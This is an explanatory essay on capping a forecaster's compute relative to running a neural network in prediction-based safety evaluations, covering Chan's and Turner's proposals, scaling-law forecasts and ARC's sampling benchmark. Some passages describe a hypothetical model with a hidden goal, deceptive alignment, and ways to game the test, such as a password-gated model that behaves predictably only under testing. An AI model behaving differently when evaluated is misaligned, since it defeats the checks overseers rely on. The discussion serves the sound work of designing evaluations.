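# How much compute a forecaster may use to predict a neural network's behaviour, compared with running it

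## What the ratio compares and why a prediction test needs one

A prediction evaluation tests how well a forecaster understands an AI model. The forecaster, who may be a person, a team or a program, predicts how the model will behave on tests that nobody has run yet. Somebody then runs the tests, and a judge compares the forecast with the results. The models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) come from training rather than from a programmer. A developer can see every weight of such a model and still not know what it will do, so a correct forecast is some evidence that the forecaster understands the model.

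In a prediction test, a forecaster who has a copy of the model can run it on the test questions and submit the results as a forecast. The score will be close to perfect but won't show whether the forecaster understands the model. One remedy is to cap the computing power (compute) allowed for the forecast at some fraction of the compute needed to run the model. This fraction is the compute ratio. No regulator appears to have adopted one. The available material consists of a few proposals, a contest with a compute budget, and experiments in which researchers measured the compute used for both a prediction and a run.

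### Chan's proposal

Alan Chan made a detailed case for prediction tests in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He took up an idea that an earlier post, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, had discussed briefly and with some doubt. Chan is concerned with generalisation, meaning how far test results carry over to conditions the tests did not cover, because users keep finding prompts that no evaluator tried. He argues that if a developer cannot predict how its model will do on an additional set of tests, it probably cannot predict what the model will do in the real world either.

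His main example is a hypothetical regulator that must approve certain high-risk models before release. The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer submits a model together with its evaluations, and the regulator builds a set of new tests from them, with more varied inputs but the same category of task.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run the new tests on the model.
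3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail.
4. For each test, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands in its answers.
6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model actually does.

A developer that gets about half the answers right has done no better than chance, and Chan argues that the regulator should then be more cautious. The regulator could require further evaluations or stricter monitoring, or block deployment until the developer predicts better.

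However, 50% is the chance level only if the model succeeds on about half the tests. If it succeeds on 90% of them, a forecaster who always answers "yes" scores 90% and has shown very little. That overall rate is also easy to guess. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that evaluators can already predict statistically how a model will do on tasks drawn from the same set as those it has taken, but that it is uncertain how a capability carries over to another context. For this reason, Chan wants the new tests to differ from the old ones, for instance in the tools that the model may use. He also offers a better baseline than chance, a control group whose members know only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. A developer that cannot beat this group probably does not understand its model very well.

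Step 2 already forbids the developer to run the tests, but a compute cap is still useful for two reasons. The ban leaves gaps, because a developer may have run very similar questions before or may own a sister model that behaves in much the same way. More importantly, forecasters have legitimate uses for compute. Chan mentions scaling laws, which extrapolate a model's performance from measurements on other models, as one technique a developer might use. Forecasters might also use white-box methods, which work from the network's weights or internal activations and not only from its outputs. Both need compute, sometimes a lot of it, and a rule that allowed none would exclude them along with the cheating.

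Chan lists compute as one of several things a regulator could limit. The regulator could restrict what the forecaster knows by giving only a high-level description of the new tests, describing only some of them, or handing over fewer of the initial results. It could also limit how much the forecaster interacts with the model, how much time it has, and how much compute it uses. Chan warns that none of these limits should be so strict that accurate prediction becomes impossible "even for well-understood models". The ratio therefore should not be set too low, because for some behaviours no known method predicts the exact outcome with much less compute than a run uses, and every forecaster would fail on them under a tight cap.

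He does not propose a number. He leaves open whether a forecaster should give different predictions for different amounts of compute, and suggests that developers try this internally, where little depends on the result and they can freely vary time, information and compute. He is also unsure whether the exercise is worthwhile, since running more evaluations and skipping the forecasts might be simpler, and forecasters might all be about equally bad.

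### Counting the cost of a run

The unit of compute here is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The EU AI Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is slightly wider and also includes assignments. AIcrowd's prediction contest counts operations instead of clock time because clock time, though easier to measure, depends on the machine. AIcrowd's *Manage Your FLOP Budget* explains that the same program has the same FLOP count on a laptop and on a cluster of graphics processors.

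One run of a network on one input is a forward pass. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each forward pass yields one more token of the answer. The usual estimate of the compute required, about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). One operation multiplies by the parameter and the other adds the result to a running sum. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses this count. Tokens in the question take as much compute as tokens in the answer, so the total is twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) uses the same formula.

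Running a model with 100 billion parameters takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If each question and its answer total 2,000 tokens, answering one question takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and a test of 1,000 questions takes 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The estimate leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues treat it as small as long as the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) exceeds one twelfth of the text length. For 2,000 tokens, that threshold is about 170, and a model with 100 billion parameters is many times wider. For an agent that works through a million tokens, the threshold would be above 80,000, and the estimate would substantially understate the compute needed for a run. The estimate also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for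 every token.

Small differences in how operations are counted cancel out only if both sides of the ratio follow the same convention. The sample code in AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas*, for instance, counts one operation per weight for a run, while the rule for language models counts two. A forecaster that counted its own work the first way and the model's runs the second way would halve its apparent compute use without doing any less work.

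### One budget, several ratios

Suppose a regulator allows 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the forecast. This is ten times the compute the network uses to produce a single answer, but one hundredth of what it uses for the whole test. Whether the budget is large relative to running the network therefore depends on which runs the ratio's denominator includes.

The denominator could also be the compute used for sampling. Sampling, or the Monte Carlo method, means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. (To estimate a probability, one counts how often the outcome occurs.) It is the obvious way to estimate how often a model refuses a request without understanding why. The standard measure of error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value. For sampling, the MSE equals the variance of the output, which measures how widely single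 results scatter, divided by the number of runs. Ten times as many runs cut the MSE to a tenth, but halving the typical error takes four times as many runs because the typical error is the square root of the MSE.

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the compute needed for sampling as the benchmark for prediction methods. ARC tries to estimate what networks do by working from their structure. The compute that sampling needs depends on the precision required. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the variance is 0.25, so a typical error of ten percentage points takes 25 runs and one of one point takes 2,500. Compared with sampling at different precisions, the same 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP give the following ratios.

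| Denominator | Its cost in FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1,000% |
| The whole test of 1,000 questions | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1% |
| Sampling, typical error of 10 points | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 40% |
| Sampling, typical error of 1 point | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.4% |

A statement such as "the forecaster may use 1% of the compute" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which compute the 1% refers to. If the 1% is a share of the compute needed to run the whole test, a regulator loosens the cap by adding questions, even though the behaviour becomes no easier to predict. With 1,000 questions, 1% covers ten full answers, from which a forecaster can estimate a 50% rate with a typical error of 16 points. With 10,000 questions, it covers a hundred answers, and the typical error drops to five points.

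Sampling many answers to the same question can also take less compute than running the model separately for each one, because the model has to process the question only once. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) counts compute this way. With a 500-token question and 1,500-token answers, a hundred answers take about a quarter less compute than a hundred separate runs.

### What one per cent covers

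The 1% cap on the whole test lets a forecaster get ten full answers from the model itself. If the task is to say yes or no on each of the 1,000 questions, and the forecaster has no other knowledge and guesses the remaining 990 at even odds, it gets about 505 right. The cap therefore stops the crudest form of cheating, which is to run the model and copy its answers. Applying the cap to each question separately would stop this even more thoroughly, because 1% of one answer is 20 tokens, and in most cases the model would not get to the end of the question with so few.

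But the forecaster could instead train a much smaller network to imitate the model's answers. An imitation model with 1 billion parameters uses a hundredth as much compute per token, so it can answer all 1,000 questions with 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is within the cap both in total and on each question. If the imitation is good, the forecasts will be good, but the forecaster will have learned nothing about why either network behaves as it does.

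A cap alone does not force a forecaster to understand the network, because insight is only one way to make accurate predictions with little compute. ARC accepts this in its White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest run with AIcrowd in which contestants receive a network's weights and must estimate its average output within a compute budget. ARC allows any method, including sampling, because it ultimately wants the best-performing algorithm, though it expects the best ones to avoid sampling. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer understands its model has more reason than ARC to examine how the forecast was made. Chan raises the possibility of grading the work behind a prediction as well as the prediction itself, though his aim is to keep developers from gaming the score by always overstating what their models can do.

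### Preparation and prediction

The imitation model takes little compute to run, but somebody has to build it first, and the distinction between these two uses of compute matters as much as the ratio itself. The preparation budget is the compute a forecaster spends studying the model before it knows the questions, and the per-prediction budget is what it spends on each forecast afterwards. If the forecaster collects 100,000 answers from the large model as training material, this takes 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the compute for the whole test, and a single round of training on them adds about another 10¹⁸. A 1% cap that covers only the per-prediction budget ignores all of this preparation. Such a cap may still be reasonable, because understanding a network may well take a lot of compute to acquire and little to use. In one version of its research goal, ARC lets the search for an explanation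 of a network take about as long as the network's training did, and limits only the time for each estimate made with it. A generous preparation budget does require that the questions stay unknown until preparation is over. Otherwise, as ARC observes, the "explanation" can contain the answer, which is why its formal statement grades the estimates over questions drawn at random. AIcrowd similarly lets contest participants include precomputed tables in their submissions but decides the final ranking on networks that no participant has seen.

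A regulator who did want to count the compute used in preparation would need a list of what to include. EU law has a precedent, because a model's training compute helps to determine its developer's duties. In its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) generally includes the runs that generate private synthetic training data, even if the developer later discards the data. It excludes the compute used to train a parent model from which a smaller one learns. Under these rules, the forecaster's compute for the imitation model would include generating the 100,000 answers but not the original training of the large model. That seems sensible for a prediction test too, since the large model exists anyway.

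The same guidelines accept estimates of training compute that are within roughly 30% of the true figure. In a ratio, that tolerance applies to both quantities. If the forecaster's compute and the model's can each be off by 30%, a reported ratio of 1% could mean a true ratio anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.9%. Regulators would do better to think in factors of ten than to argue over whether the cap should be 1% or 1.5%.

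### Fixed limits, sliding scales and curves

Once the denominator is settled, there are three basic ways to use the ratio. The simplest is a fixed limit, where the forecaster may use compute up to a stated fraction of the denominator and is judged only on accuracy. A ban on running the model at all is the extreme case. A fixed limit gives a clear result, but the result can depend on where the limit is set.

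Suppose a white-box method estimates how often a model refuses, with a typical error of five percentage points. It uses as much compute as generating ten answers, and more compute does not improve it. If the true rate is near one half, sampling needs about a hundred runs to match that accuracy. The white-box method is therefore much more accurate under a cap of 1% of the compute needed to run the 1,000-question test, which covers ten runs, but sampling is more accurate under a cap of 20%, which covers 200. A regulator who saw only one of these results would draw the wrong conclusion about the other budget.

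A sliding scale, such as the one in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, limits compute and also rewards forecasters for using less than the limit. According to AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, the score is the MSE multiplied by the share of the budget used, so lower is better for both. The multiplier has a floor, because otherwise a very inaccurate guess that used almost no compute could win. Whoever designs the score has to decide how much lost accuracy a given saving in compute can offset.

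An accuracy-budget curve avoids that decision at first. The forecaster submits predictions at several levels of compute, say 0.1%, 1% and 10% of what the test uses, and the judge plots accuracy against budget. Chan in effect raises this idea in an open question about different predictions for different amounts of compute. In the example above, the white-box method would be more accurate at small budgets and sampling would be more accurate at large ones, and the judge could see where they cross. This takes more work from everyone involved, and a regulator who has to approve or reject a model will still need to say which part of the curve matters and how accurate the predictions must be.

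## Fixed limits: no runs at all, or a stated fraction

The strictest fixed limit allows the forecaster no runs of the model. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test with this limit in a 2023 blog post, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* A milder rule would let the forecaster use a stated fraction of the model's compute. The nearest real examples come from developers who forecast the results of large language models from smaller ones and reported how much compute those took.

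### Turner's test

In Turner's test, a government gives the developer hundreds of varied prompts, with new ones for each attempt. For each prompt, the developer has to state how likely the model is to produce each possible next token, without running the model. In his example, the prompt is "In the year 2042, humans finally", and a developer might answer that the most likely next token is "unlocked", with a probability of 4%, then "achieved" with 1.5%, and so on. These predictions are much more detailed than the yes or no in Chan's procedure.

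Turner allows the developer's predictions a fixed error, measured on the logarithm of the probability and averaged over all the prompts, but he doesn't say how large it should be. The size of each error depends on the ratio between the predicted probability and the model's. Predicting 2% when the model's probability is 4% is an error of about 0.7, and so is predicting 20% when it is 40%.

Averaging can hide a few very bad predictions. If a developer's error is 0.1 on 245 of 250 prompts and 10 on the other five, the average is only about 0.3, but an error of 10 on a token means the developer's probability is wrong by a factor of more than 20,000. Turner partly addresses this by giving more weight to the prompts that matter most, such as attempts to turn the model into an agent that acts on its own.

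Turner forbids developers to use other AIs as helpers unless they can predict those helpers' outputs to the same standard. The rule is meant to stop developers from running a similar model in place of the original. The small imitation model that fits under a 1% cap would normally break this rule, because its developer understands it no better than the original.

The test is hard because nobody knows how to get the numbers without running the model, not because running it takes much compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 250 prompts of eight tokens each take 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, the same as one 2,000-token answer. Turner doubts that developers could pass even for solu-2l, a language model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters, without serious effort and a solution to superposition. Superposition occurs when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that one neuron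 takes part in several unrelated concepts. Running solu-2l on an eight-token prompt takes about 10⁸ FLOP, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

Turner considered two ways to relax the test. A regulator could start with a generous tolerance and tighten it over time, or it could ask only which algorithm the model will write in a coding task. He thought the second would be "way too easy".

Turner also asked what use a model is if its developer can work out its outputs by hand. He answers that the developer works through a few hundred forward passes to get permission for millions, and needs to be right only within the tolerance. His rules forbid running the model to make a prediction but don't limit any other computation, so a team could use a thousand times the compute of a forward pass to analyse the weights and still pass legitimately.

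### Hubinger's objections

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, wrote the earlier post that Chan took up. He repeated his objections to prediction tests in the comments on Turner's post.

A regulator can only use prompts it can write, and Hubinger objected that he saw no clear reason why success on those should carry over to the cases that matter most, such as a model that turns against its developers. No tester can set up some of those cases, such as a model that turns against its developers only when it is given the factors of a number that nobody can factor. Turner did not find that example plausible for a real network. He expected that anyone who precisely predicts token probabilities over a wide range of prompts must have some grasp of the circuits involved (the parts of the network that together carry out a step of the computation), but he was unsure and said he could imagine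 a persuasive counterexample.

Hubinger also pointed to two shortcuts. Language models learn from web text, so a forecaster who studies it and practises guessing the next word will predict much of their output. Simple counts of which words follow which also predict some of this output, and researchers have found neurons in language models that respond to particular short word sequences. The forecaster could instead train a similar model and observe its behaviour, but this adds no understanding of either model.

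Turner's helper rule excludes the similar model. On web text, he conceded part of the point. He replied that statistics provide the easiest gains, but that to get the error below a certain level, the forecaster has to start understanding the model. If he is right, the value of the test depends on setting the tolerance below that level, which nobody has measured.

Hubinger answered with a hypothetical superintelligent model that has a hidden goal and predicts web text only because doing so serves that goal. A forecaster can predict this model's behaviour well by treating it as a near-perfect predictor of web text and ignoring everything else about it. But the forecasts will fail without warning on the first input where doing something else would better serve the hidden goal. A good score is therefore evidence only about the kind of input that the tester can sample.

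Turner replied that he had a more gradual process in mind, in which developers must predict smaller models before training larger ones and repeat the test during training. He suspected that exact probabilities reveal something about a network's internals, though he couldn't say how much. He also accepted the criticism that many different algorithms could produce the same 200 sets of probabilities in his test, within a given tolerance. He suggested a harder version in which developers predict the outputs after someone alters the network's internal activations, for which web-text statistics would not be enough. The alteration could be switching off some of the network's components or pasting in activations from another prompt.

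Turner withdrew the proposal in two steps. In an edit dated 26 June 2023, he wrote that he no longer considered the test sufficient for deploying a powerful model, a concession to Hubinger about what a prediction test can establish. He now leaned towards an indefinite ban on such models, with prediction as one test among several. On 26 March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement altogether, because he had stopped believing in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. This second change concerns how dangerous the models are, so it gives no new reason to think the test is a poor measure of understanding.

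### Training a model to pass

Several commenters noticed that the developer in this test makes both the forecasts and the model, and can make a model that is easy to forecast.

The simplest method is to train the model to give dull, predictable answers unless the prompt begins with a password that the government doesn't know. The commenter who suggested this compared it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only under test conditions, and Turner agreed that it was a concern. Another commenter proposed adding a term to the training objective that pushes the model towards bigram statistics, which measure how often one word follows another. The developer could then "predict" the model from a table of those frequencies, just well enough to pass. Turner thought this would damage the model's performance too much to be worthwhile. A third commenter described a less drastic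 version, in which a developer that almost passes tunes the model to be more predictable on ordinary inputs and leaves its behaviour on unusual ones unchanged.

This kind of gaming is hard to separate from an effect that Turner wanted. He lists as a benefit that the test would reward predictable models, since developers would accept extra unpredictability only if it were worth the extra difficulty of getting approval. A model that is predictable everywhere would be an improvement, but it is a problem if the model is predictable only on the kind of prompt the government uses.

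The test also does not check whether the predicted behaviour is safe. One commenter pointed out that a developer could pass by correctly predicting that its model will cause harm. Turner agreed that safety needs separate tests.

### What a compute cap would change

A compute cap would close one loophole. A commenter said he could predict a single matrix multiplication by memorising the weights, and could also predict the function that many networks apply between multiplications to turn negative numbers into zero. Each of these steps would then be a permitted helper, and enough of them chained together make up the network itself. Turner was not worried by this, and in his exchange with Hubinger he had already suggested that developers should have to predict combinations of helpers too. The chain needs as many operations as a forward pass, so a limit of 1% per prompt would exclude it without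 any argument over what counts as a helper.

The same limit excludes a similar model of the same size, but against a small imitation model Turner's helper rule does more.

A compute cap doesn't stop a forecaster from relying on web-text statistics, because looking up a word pair in a table takes almost no compute. A tight cap might even make the problem worse by ruling out careful analysis of the weights while still allowing the table. It would be better to grade developers on how far they beat such a table, much as Chan would compare them with a control group.

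A cap on the forecaster's compute also can't stop a developer from training its model to be predictable, since that training happens before the test begins. Nor does the cap affect transfer, because it doesn't change which prompts a regulator can write.

### GPT-4's forecasts

The best-known forecasts made with a stated fraction of compute are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 is long out of date, but the report states clearly what OpenAI forecast and when. OpenAI trained much smaller models with the same methods and extrapolated from them to predict two of GPT-4's results.

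The first was GPT-4's final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to the smaller models and read off the value for GPT-4. Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and it was very accurate. The smaller models had used "at most 10,000x less compute". OpenAI evidently means that they used no more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's training compute, although the phrase literally sets a minimum.

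The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and it used smaller models trained with up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. For each group it assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, and it registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored lower than expected on the easiest problems.

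OpenAI could make this prediction only for problems that every smaller model solved at least once when given many attempts, because it had no way to estimate very low pass rates. The fraction of 1/1,000 therefore applies to abilities that the smaller models already showed.

OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance remained hard to predict. The task asks a model to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline instead of an improvement.

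These fractions are relative to the compute used to train GPT-4, which is very different from the compute needed to run it on a test. Each fraction is for a single small run, and OpenAI does not give the total for all the runs. Ten runs at 1/1,000 each would add up to 1%.

Nobody can run the finished model before training ends, so no rule is needed here to stop the forecaster from copying its answers. A small fraction is instead evidence that the forecast took little compute. It is weak evidence of understanding, because training similar models and seeing what they do is the shortcut that Hubinger described. OpenAI added a curve that relates small models to large ones, which is real knowledge about how performance grows but does not explain how GPT-4 solves a programming problem.

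OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

### Later forecasts from small models

Two later studies with openly available models show in much more detail how accurate a forecast can be with a given fraction of the compute. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the test scores of two language models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their "ladder" consists of 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes (from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four lengths of training.

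The forecast first predicts the loss on the correct answers of a test from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, using the formula L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E. It then converts this loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, because weak models should score at chance level and strong ones should level off near 100%.

Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3% of that used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Running the finished model takes far less compute. MMLU, one of the tests, has about 14,000 questions. If each takes 2,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to answer them all, so the forecast took more than 13,000 times as much compute as running the test would.

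The accuracy varied widely from one test to the next, although the same 16 models produced every forecast.

| Test | Error for the 7-billion model, in percentage points | Error for the 13-billion model, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
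| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Bhagia and colleagues also tried smaller budgets. Their forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score was off by 1.3% of the true score when they used the full ladder, and by about 12% when they used only 0.1% of the model's training compute.

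The format of the questions mattered even more. In the forecasts above, the model's answer is the option it finds most likely as a piece of text. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, and small models do no better than chance at this. The researchers therefore had to fit the second step to early results from the large models, up to about 50% of the way through training for the 7-billion-parameter model and 25% for the 13-billion one. The resulting forecasts were accurate to within half a percentage point, but they required up to half of the training compute, compared with about 3% for the same exam questions in the first format.

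*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces another difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. A model can grow steadily more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong if its confidence in a wrong option grows faster.

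In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a curve of prediction accuracy against compute budget. Developers usually choose between two collections of training text by training small models on both. To test this method, the team trained models on 25 collections, in 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. They plotted how often the smaller models correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, against the small run's share of the compute needed to train that model. Models with 150 million parameters, which need roughly 2% of the compute, were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

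On average across ten tests, each tenfold increase in compute improved the choices by a roughly constant amount, but the pattern varied between tests. On ARC-Easy, the smaller models gave reliable predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On HellaSwag, extra compute made little difference up to a threshold, after which accuracy climbed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, nothing beat a trivial guess except partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models.

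### One number for every behaviour

A single fixed number is practical because everybody knows the rule beforehand and a regulator can check it without judging how clever a method is. Enforcing a ban on running the model requires only control over who has access to it, and enforcing a cap on training compute requires only the records of the training runs.

The drawback of a stated fraction is that it is strict for one behaviour and lax for another. In the study by Magnusson and colleagues, a cap of 1% of training compute would be about a thousand times what a forecaster needs to compare training data on ARC-Easy, but too little for a useful forecast on BoolQ. Under the same cap, Bhagia and colleagues could not have used their full ladder of small models to forecast the 7-billion-parameter model.

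Even for a single test, the right compute cap depends on what the forecaster has to predict. Predicting which training data will produce a better score on ARC-Easy takes very little compute, because scores differ widely between datasets. But when Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict the score itself, ARC-Easy gave some of the largest errors, and extra compute did not help.

A percentage cap also becomes looser as models grow. Bhagia and colleagues applied their ladder to a third model, with 32 billion parameters. The same 16 small models used only 0.45% as much compute as training that model. The 1% cap would have allowed this forecast and forbidden the other two, which had smaller errors.

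How a forecaster measures a behaviour can also change how much compute the forecast needs. Magnusson and colleagues first judged small models by whether they solved the programming problems in HumanEval and a similar test, and the results were almost useless for choosing training data. When they instead measured the probability the same models gave to the correct solutions, the results identified the better training data about 80% of the time. On two mathematics tests, this helped only when the researchers also replaced the score they were trying to predict with a probability. A developer under a fixed cap would have good reason to ask to change the predicted quantity in this way, and the regulator would have to decide whether the new quantity still measures what it cares about.

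One response is to set a separate cap for each behaviour, but the regulator then needs some sign in advance of how hard each one is to predict. Bhagia and colleagues suggest measuring how much a small model's results fluctuate near the end of its training. Across ten tests, the fluctuation in loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second step of their forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model. However, most of that correlation comes from one test, WinoGrande, which had by far the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation recalculated from their published figures is only about 0.3, which is too weak a basis for setting caps.

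## Matching random sampling at every budget

Giving each behaviour its own cap requires some measure of how hard that behaviour is to predict. ARC uses sampling as the measure. Its standard is that, at any budget, a forecaster who works from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one who uses the same compute for sampling. This standard doesn't require anyone to choose a percentage, because the required accuracy depends on the budget and the quantity being estimated.

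### The sampling baseline

The MSE of sampling is σ²/N, where σ² is the output's variance and N is the number of runs. Variances of independent outputs add, so the sum of N outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The average is unbiased, so its variance is also its MSE.

If one run takes C FLOP, N runs take B = NC FLOP. Sampling with a budget of B therefore achieves

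MSE = σ²C / B

On a log-log plot of error against compute budget, random sampling is a straight line. A forecaster meets ARC's standard if its error never rises above that line.

The formula also converts accuracy into a compute ratio, which is the method's compute divided by the compute sampling needs to reach the same accuracy. If a method's MSE is a hundredth of what sampling achieves with the same budget, sampling would need a hundred times the compute to match it, so the method's ratio is 1%. ARC's standard amounts to a ratio of at most 100% at every level of accuracy.

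The model with 100 billion parameters can generate a hundred answers with 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If it refuses about half of all requests, a forecaster with this budget has to estimate the refusal rate with a typical error of five percentage points or less. If it refuses about 10%, the limit is three points, because the sampled answers vary less. The white-box method in the earlier example beats sampling only up to a budget of a hundred answers, so it fails this standard, which applies at every budget.

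### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a method meeting this standard always exists, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. In the first version, every network architecture has an estimator, which is a program that receives a network's weights, a tolerance ε and some advice about the network's structure. For every setting of the weights, there is advice with which the estimator meets three conditions at every tolerance:

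1. It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs.
3. It is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces the average from the network's structure and does not assume that a sample is representative.

The advice can't be much longer than the network's list of weights. ARC thinks this is long enough, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object's structure to be far larger than the object itself.

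ARC revised this version because the advice could contain the answer. In the revision, the network takes two inputs, a context and a random input. The estimator receives the context only after the advice is final, and must then estimate the network's average output over the random input. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to write down in the advice. In a refusal test, the context could be a user's question, and the random input could be the randomness in how the model words its answer.

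The revised version compares average errors over random contexts, not errors on each context, because a context could encode an arbitrary computer program. The advice cannot depend on the context, so it would not help analyse the worst such program.

Another problem is that useful advice might exist without anyone being able to find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" variant, in which a second program monitors training and builds the advice as training proceeds. At worst, this would roughly double the compute needed to produce a model.

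The third condition is the hardest to define precisely. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network always outputs 0, but the estimator runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer a hundred divided by the number of possible inputs, which is almost zero, because nothing it has found in the network's structure implies that the other inputs also give 1. If the network does always output 1, this answer is far worse than sampling's, but ARC expects that short advice could explain why the output is always 1, and the estimator could then answer 1.

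In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center reduces the condition to a rule against ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. An estimator may still choose at random which parts of a network to examine. In the post's average-case form of the principle, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of a given architecture. This form needs no advice because random weights contain no structure for advice to point out.

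ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling, because structure sometimes helps very little. For example, a network might have 100 input bits, of which only ten affect the output, and by chance output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%. An estimator whose advice specifies the ten bits can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. But with a budget of 512 runs, it can check only half of them and has to assume that the rest split evenly. Its MSE is then about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even here will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

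Nobody has proved the principle, and a full proof would first need a formal definition of "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't have. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call the general conjecture bold. It would imply, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another as well by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies as by watching them play. Their intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than choosing at random. ARC's executive director goes further in *Returning to ARC*, conjecturing that for all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra compute than those from the best empirical method.

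### Estimating a network's average without running it

The paper by Wu and colleagues at ARC contains the strongest evidence for the principle so far. It concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and applies a simple function to each result. In the main experiments this function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The width n is how many numbers each layer holds, and the depth d is the number of hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output.

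Wu and colleagues used untrained networks. They drew every weight at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), as developers commonly do before training starts, and drew the inputs from a Gaussian too. As in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, the estimator receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate each output's average over all inputs. The average over all possible networks would be much easier to find. It is zero because positive and negative weights in the last layer are equally likely.

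Their method, cumulant propagation, passes an approximate description of the numbers through the network in place of actual inputs. The description consists of cumulants, which are summary statistics. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method works as follows:

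1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. At each multiplication by weights, it computes the new cumulants from the old ones by an exact rule.
3. At each ReLU, it uses an approximate formula, because the exact one has infinitely many terms.
4. After the last layer, it reports the first-order cumulants, which are its estimates of the average outputs.

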